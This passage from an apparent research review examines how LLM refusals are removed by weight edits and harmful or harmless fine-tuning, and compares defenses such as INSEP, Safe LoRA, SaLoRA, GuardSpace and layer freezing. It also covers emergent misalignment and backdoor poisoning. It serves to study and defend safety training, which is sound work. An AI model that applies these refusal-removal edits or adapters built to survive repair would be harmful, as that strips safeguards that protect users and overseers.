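If harmful requests average 7.2 along the direction, harmless ones average 2.2, and each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 5² / 2 = 12.5. Narrowing the gap between the averages from 5 to 1 lowers it to 0.5, and the averages are then much less useful for finding which direction matters.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defenses on eight models, using four kinds of weight edit and one test in which they supplied a compliant opening to the model's answer. They scored harm from 0 to 1 and checked whether answers were coherent and addressed the question. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-7B. Booster is a training method meant to protect models from harmful fine-tuning, and ReFAT trains models to refuse with the refusal direction removed. The overall score combines harm,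 answer quality, willingness to answer harmless requests and MMLU, and higher is better.

| Defense | Harm, standard edit | Highest harm in any test | Coherent answers | Direct answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 0.471 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.864 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.770 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 0.551 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.041 | 0.117 | 53.8% | 52.7% | 0.416 |
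| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 0.291 |

The aliases had the lowest harm scores of the five, but nearly half of the model's answers were incoherent, so harm scores alone don't show which method worked best. ReFAT did little here, although Muhamed and colleagues found that it reduced compliance after a standard edit to 4.4% in Llama-3-8B, so success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another. ReFAT also made Llama-3-8B refuse many harmless requests.

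INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models. On Qwen, MMLU stayed at 78%, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell only from 94.9% to 93.6%. But INSEP's designers ran the comparison themselves, and most of the edits used requests that overlapped with INSEP's training data. The comparison also didn't include an attacker who optimizes new directions against the defended model. Nor do the results show that refusal now uses more directions, since it could depend on a different direction or on a pattern that averages don't reveal.

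### Fine-tuning is a different test

For someone using a personal adapter, the main concern is whether refusals survive further training, but the evidence for these defenses is almost entirely about direct edits to the refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues state that they did not evaluate harmful fine-tuning, and Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the attacks they consider. Truong tests the aliases only against direct removal of the direction, and in their main experiments, Abu Shairah and colleagues test longer refusals only against the same attack.

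There is little reason to expect decoys or aliases to help against fine-tuning. They make it harder to find the refusal direction by comparing averages, but fine-tuning follows the gradient of the training loss and can weaken refusals without finding that direction. INSEP may have the same limitation. It makes harmful and harmless requests hard to separate, but a model can comply with every request without distinguishing between them, so INSEP would not stop training from producing such a model.

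Longer refusals and deliberate backups may have a better chance of surviving fine-tuning. If refusals share more of the model's mechanisms with ordinary writing, training that preserves the writing might also preserve some of the refusals. Longer refusals also don't depend on opening with "I cannot", so changing the model's usual opening might do less damage. But a model that starts by explaining the topic has already begun to answer, and a small change might be enough to make it continue. These are guesses until someone tests them by fine-tuning the models.

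Booster, a defense against fine-tuning, provides some evidence in the other direction. When Brugere and colleagues tested it against edits, its protection carried over only partly. On Qwen, it roughly halved the harm from the standard edit but reduced the highest harm score only from 0.847 to 0.770.

The most useful experiment for personal adapters would compare two versions of the same model, one trained on long refusals and the other on short refusals of the same requests. Researchers could then train identical adapters on harmless data for both versions and measure how often each complies with harmful requests. If the version trained on long refusals complied less often, that would suggest developers can reduce accidental loss of refusal by changing how they teach models to refuse.

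## Whether protecting the critical weights protects refusals

Developers can also leave safety training as it is and limit what later fine-tuning changes. If refusals depend on a separate part of the model, protecting that part should preserve them while the rest learns the new task.

### Freezing the critical weights

Wei and colleagues scored the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance for refusals, froze the top-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table shows how often the model then complied with harmful requests, measured by keyword matching.

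| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved the damage from ten examples but hardly reduced the damage from a hundred. Freezing 9.6% made no difference, which is stronger evidence against the idea that protecting the critical weights protects refusals. The weights whose removal had disabled refusals came mostly from about the top 5%, so this freeze should have covered most of them.

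Even the benefit of freezing 67.3% of the weights may have little to do with safety, because freezing that many slows any kind of learning. The published results include no run that froze an equal number of other weights. The rates are far above the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured after one full pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, and keyword matching may account for part of that gap.

Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen ones. Freezing the weights that produce a refusal signal doesn't stop other weights from overriding it, as happened in Guo and colleagues' Llama model.

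### Freezing layers

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested a coarser form of protection, freezing whole layers. They first fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, then copied the original model's activations into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at every word. In each model, refusals returned abruptly once the copy reached a certain layer, which was layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The damage therefore seemed to lie in that layer or earlier ones, so they froze Llama's first 18 layers, and the layers up to the matching depth in the other five models, and repeated the training.

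Refusals still fell from at least 91% of the test requests in the original models to at most 4% in the partly frozen ones. When the researchers copied activations into the new Llama model, refusals returned at layer 27 or 28, rather than at layer 15 as before.

The damage had moved to higher layers, while the model's own means of refusing stayed where it was. Some of that movement was unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in both models, so copying their activations changes nothing and the recovery point has to lie above them. But the recovery point could have been just above the frozen layers, and it was about ten layers higher than that in Llama and two to nine layers higher in the other models. When the researchers froze only Llama's first six layers, the recovery point stayed at layer 15, so training still did its damage there when the layers there were free to change.

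Training also changed the unfrozen layers more. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the Llama model, the total size of the update fell to 55% of its unrestricted size, but the average change to each trainable matrix grew by 57%.

They also tried freezing the middle layers that an earlier paper had identified as "safety layers" in four other models. That paper had tested the freeze on ordinary data and on data with hidden triggers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with these layers frozen, refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, no better overall than with the same number of higher layers frozen.

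The freeze did have some effect that a count of refusals does not measure. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained neither a stock refusal nor anything unsafe rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these answers restated the request and said it was illegal or unethical. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model had almost no such effect, so the location of the frozen layers matters to some extent.

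Freezing worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, the Llama model with 18 frozen layers still refused 91% to 96% of requests, compared with 0% to 5% without the freeze and 16% to 24% with the freeze at the other end of the model. Lee and colleagues also trained adapters on 100 examples, five of them harmful and the rest ordinary instructions. The freeze kept refusals at 74% to 92%, and the model learned the ordinary examples almost as well as it did without the freeze. When 15 of the 100 examples were harmful, refusals fell to between 8% and 14%. A service could therefore use a freeze to protect customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but anyone who chose the data could defeat the freeze by including more of them.

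### Projecting a weight change

Projection is a more precise tool than freezing, because it restricts the direction of a change and leaves every weight free to move. Suppose an adapter changes three weights by (2, 5, 0), and the supposed safety subspace contains all combinations of two perpendicular directions, *u*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and *u*₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The change then splits into two parts:

```
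component along u₁:   2 × 1                     = 2
component along u₂:   5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8         = 3
part inside:          2 × u₁ + 3 × u₂           = (2, 1.8, 2.4)
part outside:         (2, 5, 0) − (2, 1.8, 2.4) = (0, 3.2, −2.4)
```

The whole change has a length of about 5.39, the part inside 3.61 and the part outside 4, so a defense that keeps only one part, whichever it is, makes the change smaller.

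Some published defenses keep the part of a fine-tuning update that lies inside the safety subspace, because it agrees with the changes safety training made, while others keep the part outside, because any change inside the subspace might disturb refusals.

For a real adapter *BA*, the directions form the columns of a matrix *U*, and the projection matrix is *P* = *UU*ᵀ. Multiplying on the left, *P* × *BA*, restricts what the adapter can add to a layer's output, while multiplying on the right, *BA* × *P*, restricts which inputs affect the adapter.

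#### Keeping what agrees with safety training

Hsu and colleagues introduced Safe LoRA in 2024. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's and treats the difference as what safety training changed. For each weight matrix, it projects the trained adapter onto the main directions of that difference. If the adapter and its projection differ by more than a set threshold, it replaces the adapter with the projection.

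Besides safety, the difference between a chat model and its base model includes everything the chat model learned about following instructions, holding a conversation and formatting an answer.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, start from the same difference but avoid an all-or-nothing choice. They find its main directions on both the input and output sides of each matrix, then split the adapter into four blocks, according to whether each side lies inside or outside. The block inside on both sides stays as it is. Every other block shrinks by

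```
factor = 1 / ( 1 + block's share / (inside share + 0.05) )
```

where a share is a fraction of the adapter's squared length. Suppose 20% is inside on both sides, 60% is outside on both, and the two mixed blocks have 10% each. The large outside block shrinks to 1 / (1 + 0.6 / 0.25) = 0.29 of its length and the mixed blocks to 0.71. The adapter as a whole shrinks to about 60% of its original length.

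#### Staying clear of harmful requests

SaLoRA and GuardSpace take their subspaces from activations, so they don't need a base model. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the chat model and records each matrix's output. It then finds the 32 leading directions of that output and prevents the adapter from writing along them throughout training. This restriction makes training harder, so SaLoRA also starts the adapter from directions that matter for the user's task. Without this start, it did worse than an ordinary adapter on reasoning tests.

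GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues' method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restricts the adapter's inputs. It records the inputs to each matrix on 520 harmful prompts and finds their null space, the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. The adapter can respond only to the part of an input that lies in this null space.

In the toy example, suppose the inputs from harmful prompts are always combinations of *u*₁ and *u*₂. The outside part of the adapter, (0, 3.2, −2.4), then has no effect on them. It gives 19.2 − 19.2 = 0 for the harmful input (0, 6, 8), but 3.2 for the harmless input (0, 1, 0). However much training changes the adapter within these limits, the model will process those harmful prompts exactly as before.

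The guarantee covers only the prompts used to build the null space, so protection for other harmful requests depends on whether they produce similar activations. It also doesn't cover the answer that follows the prompt. Covering the prompt may be enough in many cases, because the first word of the answer depends only on the prompt, and a refusal that has begun usually continues.

An exact null space may not exist. If the 520 prompts contain more tokens than a layer has dimensions, their activations could have at least a small component in every direction, and a working version would have to treat very small components as zero.

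### How well the methods worked

In their own tests, Li and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on Alpaca. Harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0% to 23.7% with an ordinary adapter, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. However, the harmful prompts that defined the subspace came from the same collection as the test requests. In a separate experiment on commonsense reasoning, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy and an ordinary adapter averaged 59.2%.

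SaLoRA did much worse in tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who trained on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. They used a single random seed and detected refusals by matching phrases.

| Adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions followed | Gemma-3-4B, harmful compliance | Gemma-3-4B, instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
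| Ordinary | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA brought harmful compliance below its starting level in both models. It kept all of the improvement in instruction following in Gemma but only 60% of it in Llama. With the same threshold for both models, Safe LoRA almost fully protected Gemma's refusals but did not protect Llama's at all.

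Zhang and colleagues tested Safe LoRA and GuardSpace on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples. In this table, harm is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Harm, original | Harm, ordinary adapter | Harm, Safe LoRA | Harm, GuardSpace | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ordinary adapter | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Accuracy, GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
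| Llama 2 7B | 2.4% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 23.8% | 23.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.8% | 30.0% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 49.0% | 66.4% | 50.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% | 50.0% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 77.2% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 70.2% |

Safe LoRA looks less like a safety filter when accuracy is considered. In Qwen and Gemma, it removed most of the harm, but accuracy also returned almost exactly to the original model's level, as if most of the fine-tuning had been undone. In Llama, it preserved the accuracy gain but also much of the harm. When the training data contained no harmful examples, Llama's results with Safe LoRA were identical to those with an ordinary adapter (8.8% harm and 24.6% accuracy), so the threshold probably left the adapter unchanged.

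GuardSpace kept harm below 4% and accuracy near or above the ordinary adapter's, even in Gemma, which fine-tuning had made worse at mathematics. The projection provided most of the protection. Removing it raised harm in Llama to 52.0%, while removing GuardSpace's special starting point raised it only to 5.2%.

### Four tests of the safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether such subspaces are specifically related to safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They defined the subspace by weight differences, first between the chat model and its base, then between the base model and a copy they trained only on safe answers. A third version, trained with direct preference optimization, gave similar results.

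They first fine-tuned each model separately on useful data (mathematics problems) and harmful data, then kept only the part of each update inside the supposed safety subspace. For comparison, they did the same with random subspaces of the same size. All the subspaces retained about the same share of both updates, but the parts in the safety subspace affected behavior more than the random parts did. The mathematics update improved accuracy more, and the harmful update increased harmfulness more. The main directions of safety training seem to be ones in which any change has a large effect.

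Their next experiment is closer to what a defense has to do. They trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update inside the safety subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical accuracy. Removing the part inside a random subspace instead reduced harmfulness by a similar amount, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

A third test asked whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues took the main directions of two updates at a time and calculated how much the resulting subspaces overlap:

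```
overlap = (sum of squared cosine similarities between the two sets of directions)
          / (number of directions in the smaller set)
```

Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, while random planes in 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.0005. If a safety subspace existed, the updates from safety training and harmful training should overlap most, since they push the same behavior in opposite directions. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the chat models, and the useful and safety updates overlapped most in the models trained only on safe answers.

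Finally, they compared activations on mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. The activations on the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those on the mathematics problems.

The last test does not establish Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. Suppose harmful requests average 7 along some direction and harmless ones average 2. Both groups have components along that direction, so their subspaces overlap completely, but a cutoff at 4.5 still separates them well. Probes and the refusal direction both rely on such a gap. An overlap score that averages over many directions would also barely reflect a single direction that mattered for refusals.

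The projection experiments are stronger evidence because they measured behavior. Their main weakness is that harmfulness rose little in the Qwen models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on the mixture raised the harmfulness score only from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale, so a selective reduction would be hard to detect.

### Different subspaces under one name

The two sides of this dispute often mean different things by a safety subspace. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA use the difference between chat and base weights. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this same difference, so their criticism applies directly to both methods. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and describe their subspace as a proxy that may also reflect other things the model learned.

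SaLoRA and GuardSpace derive their subspaces from activations on harmful prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues measured overlap in activations but did not try projecting an update away from them. GuardSpace also assumes only that the model can learn the new task using directions that harmful prompts don't use, which is a weaker assumption than safety having a separate subspace. Sorting news articles or solving school mathematics may need few such directions, so success on these tasks doesn't guarantee success on more varied ones.

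Wei and colleagues define the critical region as the parts of the model that matter for refusals, excluding those that also matter for general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues did not exclude this overlap. The main directions of safety training could therefore be entangled with general ability while a small remaining part matters mostly for refusals. But the freezing test suggests that fine-tuning could remove refusals without changing that part.

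Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, reporting in *LSSF* that the safety subspace is stable during fine-tuning and isolated from general ability. They identify this subspace from activations on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then train a copy of the model on harmful answers, reverse the resulting weight change, and add only the part inside the subspace to the fine-tuned model.

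After Llama-3.1-8B had learned to sort news articles, this repair raised its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 4% to 100% and lowered its accuracy only from 86% to 85%. An older method that adds the whole reversed change reached a 51% refusal rate and 69% accuracy. These results support the idea that restricting the repair to a subspace avoids some side effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, the older method did almost as well as the newer one, with a 99% refusal rate and the same accuracy. Making a model refuse more is also easier than separating the harmful part of an update from the useful part, so a successful repair doesn't show that the two can be separated.

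All these methods fix the subspace without accounting for how training moves the weights. But the curvature argument of Springer and colleagues implies that training can turn toward sensitive directions that a fixed projection misses.

### Whether shrinking the update is enough

Projecting an update onto a subspace shrinks it unless it already lies in that subspace. A smaller update does less damage to refusals, and it may still teach most of the task, since the last part of training often adds little accuracy. A defense could therefore appear to have found the safety subspace when it had only shrunk the adapter's update.

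The control shrinks the original update to the length of the part inside the subspace, without changing the update's direction. In the toy example, that part is 0.67 times as long as the original, so the control is 0.67 × (2, 5, 0) = (1.34, 3.35, 0). If a model with this change refuses as often as one with the projected change, the choice of subspace made no difference to refusals.

Lee and colleagues ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B with a Safe LoRA-style projection, after training on 100 harmful examples. They used two ordinary harmful adapters and two that an attacker had built to survive a different repair, which deletes the adapter's two strongest directions. The table shows refusal rates after each treatment at the strictest threshold.

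| Harmful adapter | No repair | Projection | Shrinking to the same length | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on attention and MLP matrices | 0% | 88–96% | 48–78% | 2–36% |
| Ordinary, on attention matrices only | 0% | 80–94% | 28–70% | 2–22% |
| Built to resist repair, first version | 0% | 94–98% | 94–98% | 44–78% |
| Built to resist repair, second version | 2–6% | 92–94% | 92–94% | 94–96% |

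Shrinking alone restored a large share of the refusals. The projection restored more than shrinking did for the ordinary adapters, so the direction mattered as well, but it did no better for the other two. The random subspace is a less useful comparison because it left 42% to 46% of the adapter's length, while the projection left only 8% to 17%.

With so little of the adapter remaining, it might lose the ability to do a user's task along with the harmful behavior. The experiment couldn't show this, because the adapters had learned nothing useful. The projection restored at most 4% of refusals after ordinary harmful training when the threshold was 0.5. According to Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, that is the default in Safe LoRA's released code.

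These results are also hard to reconcile with the first experiment of Ponkshe and colleagues, in which the part of a harmful update inside the chat-minus-base subspace did more harm than an equally large part inside a random subspace. The Safe LoRA operator that Lee and colleagues used weights the directions of the chat-minus-base difference very unequally, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues weighted their chosen directions equally. This may explain the conflict, but nobody has tested it.

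The same control would be most valuable for CSULoRA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not compare with plain shrinking. Researchers could shrink an ordinary adapter in small steps and record harmful compliance and task accuracy at each step. To show a benefit over shrinking, CSULoRA would have to produce less harmful compliance than the shrunken adapter at the same accuracy.

SaLoRA and GuardSpace restrict the adapter during training, so a fair comparison would train with a random subspace of the same size and the same special starting point. Shrinking the update is unlikely to explain SaLoRA's results, because SaLoRA blocks 32 output directions, and in a layer with 4,096 of them a random update would lose less than 1% of its squared length. GuardSpace may block many more. Its harm score fell from 24.8% with 120 harmful prompts to 4–6% with more than 220. This could be because more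 prompts represent harmful requests better, or because they leave the adapter fewer directions in which to learn. Accuracy stayed about the same, which favors the first explanation, and a random subspace of matching size would test it.

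## Whether low rank itself makes refusal loss more likely

Full fine-tuning can make any change to a matrix that a rank-8 adapter can, so a low rank gives training no new way to remove refusals. It may still affect how often training removes them. An update limited to fewer directions might miss the ones that refusals depend on, or it might rely on them more heavily.

Arditi and colleagues' rank-one edit shows that a low-rank update can remove refusals, but the evidence is mixed on whether training under a low-rank limit removes them more or less often than full fine-tuning on the same data.

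### Adapters and full fine-tuning on harmless data

Guo and colleagues repeated their harmless fine-tuning with rank-32 adapters and increased the data from 100 Alpaca examples to 5,000. The table shows harmful compliance, followed by MMLU scores after 5,000 examples.

| Starting model | Full, 100 | Adapter, 100 | Full, 5,000 | Adapter, 5,000 | MMLU, full | MMLU, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
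| Llama, as released | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% | 28.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% | 30.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% | 27.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% | 50.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% | 49.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen, about 10,000 extra | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% | 48.5 | 70.5 |

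The adapters did much less damage after 100 examples, but their advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, especially in Llama. Guo and colleagues explain that a low-rank update disturbs the sensitive directions less at first, but its changes accumulate.

The adapters may also have learned less. With 100 examples, each adapter received only about 20 weight updates, starting from zero, and the released Llama model's MMLU score fell only from 68.6 to 68.2. With 5,000 examples, by contrast, full fine-tuning reduced Llama's MMLU score almost to the level of guessing. Because the two methods changed the model by different amounts at both dataset sizes, and only one rank was tested, the results can't separate the effect of low rank from the effect of a smaller change.

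The adapters' damage was also more selective. In the Llama model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 31.2% while MMLU stayed at about 63, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the increase.

In Springer and colleagues' tests of two small models, any protection from low rank seemed to depend on the training data. On four harmless datasets, adapters left the models less harmful than full fine-tuning did in seven of eight comparisons. On openly harmful answers, adapters left both models more harmful than full fine-tuning did. This would make sense if refusal loss is a side effect of harmless training but the main thing harmful training teaches. Limiting the directions in which weights can change can reduce side effects while still letting the model learn what its examples teach.

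Training fewer parameters doesn't always make fine-tuning safer. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared 235 versions of four chat models after fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Low-rank adapters were generally safer than prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors added to the prompt and leaves every weight unchanged. Results also varied greatly by model. Gemma-7B lost the most safety, while Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly. The study did not include full fine-tuning.

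*SPQR* (2025) compared harmless fine-tuning at ranks 4, 8 and 16 in image generators. The higher ranks damaged safety more. Image generators don't refuse the way chat models do, so this is only indirect evidence about refusals.

### Broad misalignment at low rank

The best evidence that low rank does harm comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had unmentioned security flaws. They then asked it eight harmless questions unrelated to code and collected 800 answers at each rank.

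| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment fell as rank rose, while insecure coding rose unevenly, but these results came from only one training seed. In a separate comparison, a rank-32 adapter produced 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning produced 0.3%, and the difference held across four training seeds.

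Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small update has too little capacity to build a separate skill of writing insecure code. Shifting the model's general character toward misbehavior takes less capacity and also makes the training answers more likely. With a larger update, training can build the narrow skill and leave the model's character mostly unchanged.

The test of this explanation used a "persona" direction, the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. In the original model, moving activations along this direction lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004, so the shortcut no longer helped. But the original model's slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the apparent benefit was unrelated to insecurity, which weakens the explanation.

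The effect also depends on the model. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. The larger Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code, but its broad misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a borderline difference, so size isn't the whole explanation.

Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment either. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They also cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. They suggest that in these cases the task is closer to broad misalignment, so training reaches it without a shortcut. However, their direct measure of that distance was weak, and without a better one, the theory can be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

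### How robust the phenomenon is

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how well researchers understand emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice, with either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Even the single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce broad misalignment, as were the rank-32 adapters. Drake and Eberstadt's 14-billion-parameter model hardly responded to insecure code at any rank, so the training data seems to matter at least as much as the rank.

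Rao and colleagues found that the model's apparent resistance to being misaligned again came largely from a difference in answer length. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust the phenomenon is.

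This criticism doesn't directly explain the trend with rank, because Drake and Eberstadt used the same examples at every rank. More importantly for refusals, Rao and colleagues also found that their misaligned models showed no strong change on StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions, and a model can become hostile in conversation while still refusing to help with a crime. Drake and Eberstadt's trend therefore can't be read as a trend in refusal loss.

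### Poisoned data

Experiments with deliberately corrupted data give mixed results. Liang, Hu and colleagues mainly tested BERT-large, an older model that they trained to classify text, in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025). When they randomly reversed some training labels, rank-8 adapters lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. When they planted a backdoor, a short string meant to force a chosen label, the adapters resisted it better, by up to 30% on some datasets.

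Varying the rank from 4 to 512 showed the same trade-off, with higher ranks making the model more robust to wrong labels but more vulnerable to backdoors. Liang and colleagues argue that a low rank simplifies what the model can learn, which makes a hidden trigger harder to learn but leaves the model more sensitive to noise.

However, the experiments used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank adapters than for high-rank ones, so rank may not explain all of the difference. Both attacks also differ from harmful examples in a user's data. Harmful examples all push the model toward compliance, unlike random errors, and they don't need a trigger.

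### Adding refusals with rank one

A low-rank update can also teach a model to refuse. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models initially had high reasoning scores but poor safety. Full fine-tuning made them safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices achieved similar safety while keeping reasoning close to its original level.

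In the 14-billion-parameter model, rank one gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning among the ranks tested. Adapting one of the three matrices in each MLP was enough, and adapting 16 middle layers worked almost as well as adapting all 48.

The full fine-tuning runs show how far tendency can differ from capacity. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of each weight change, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially:

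```
stable rank = sum of squared strengths of all directions
              / squared strength of the strongest direction
```

Four directions with strengths of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have a stable rank of 36 / 9 = 4. With strengths of 3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the stable rank is about 1.03 because one direction dominates. Full fine-tuning produced a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, although a rank-one change could have taught the refusals. Training without a rank limit doesn't find the smallest sufficient change, and the extra directions may have caused the damage to reasoning.

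Xue and Mirzasoleiman support this explanation with a simplified linear model in which the new task and the old ability use perpendicular directions. If the adapter has enough rank for the new task, the damage to the old ability is at most roughly

```
C × (adapter rank − rank needed) / (effective dimensions of the old ability)
```

where *C* is the loss from forgetting the old ability entirely. A rank-9 adapter for a task that needs rank one has eight spare directions. These could cost up to half of an ability that uses 16 dimensions, but only 1% of one that uses 800. In this theory, low rank protects whatever complex ability the model already had. If refusal is simple, it is the kind of behavior that spare directions could easily overwrite.

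*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also reports that low-rank refusal training improved safety across several model architectures with negligible loss of general ability. One exception is Qwen2-1.5B, a small chat model without special reasoning training, for which Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no good balance between safety and usefulness.

Low-rank updates can add or remove refusals, so refusal seems easy to change in either direction when training targets it. This gives little evidence about how often training on an unrelated task will affect refusals.

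### Scaling, learning rate and update size

Comparisons of rank often change the strength of training too. In practice, most LoRA software multiplies the adapter by a scaling factor *s*, so the new weights are *W* + *s* × *BA*. There are two common rules for choosing it from the rank *r* and a setting called α:

```
usual rule:             s = α / r
rank-stabilized rule:   s = α / √r
```

With α fixed at 64, the usual rule gives a factor of 64 at rank 1 and 1 at rank 64, while the rank-stabilized rule gives 64 and 8. If α is always twice the rank, the rank-stabilized factor rises from 2 at rank 1 to 16 at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt used the rank-stabilized rule but don't state α for each rank in their series, so their rank-1 adapter could have had a much larger or much smaller factor than their rank-64 adapter.

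The studies also chose very different learning rates for adapters relative to full fine-tuning.

| Study | Training data | What it measured | Adapter learning rate / full learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Harmless instructions | Harmful compliance | 4 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Insecure code | Broad misalignment | 0.5 |
| Liang and colleagues | Corrupted classification data | Accuracy and backdoors | 10 |
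| *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* | Refusals | Safety and general ability | 10 |

Using the same learning rate for full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters wouldn't make the comparison fair. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that full fine-tuning forgets earlier abilities when the rate is too high, and that adapters learn slowly when it is too low.

Lee and colleagues restored many refusals just by shrinking a harmful adapter, so a smaller update could account for much of the protection that Guo and colleagues observed. Update size explains Drake and Eberstadt's results less well. Full fine-tuning moved their model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did, yet produced far less misalignment. When they penalized full fine-tuning for moving the weights far from their starting values, misalignment still never exceeded about 1.1%.

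Harm can also vary widely at a fixed rank. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.2-3B with reversed human preferences. The average harmful compliance rate was 26.6% after reversing preferences about harmlessness and 15.3% after reversing those about helpfulness, compared with 11.2% for adapters trained normally. In a small preliminary test, both kinds of reversed training changed the weights by the same amount after the same number of steps, so the difference probably came from the direction of the change. Longer training on reversed harmlessness preferences also raised compliance until it leveled off.

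### A fair test of rank

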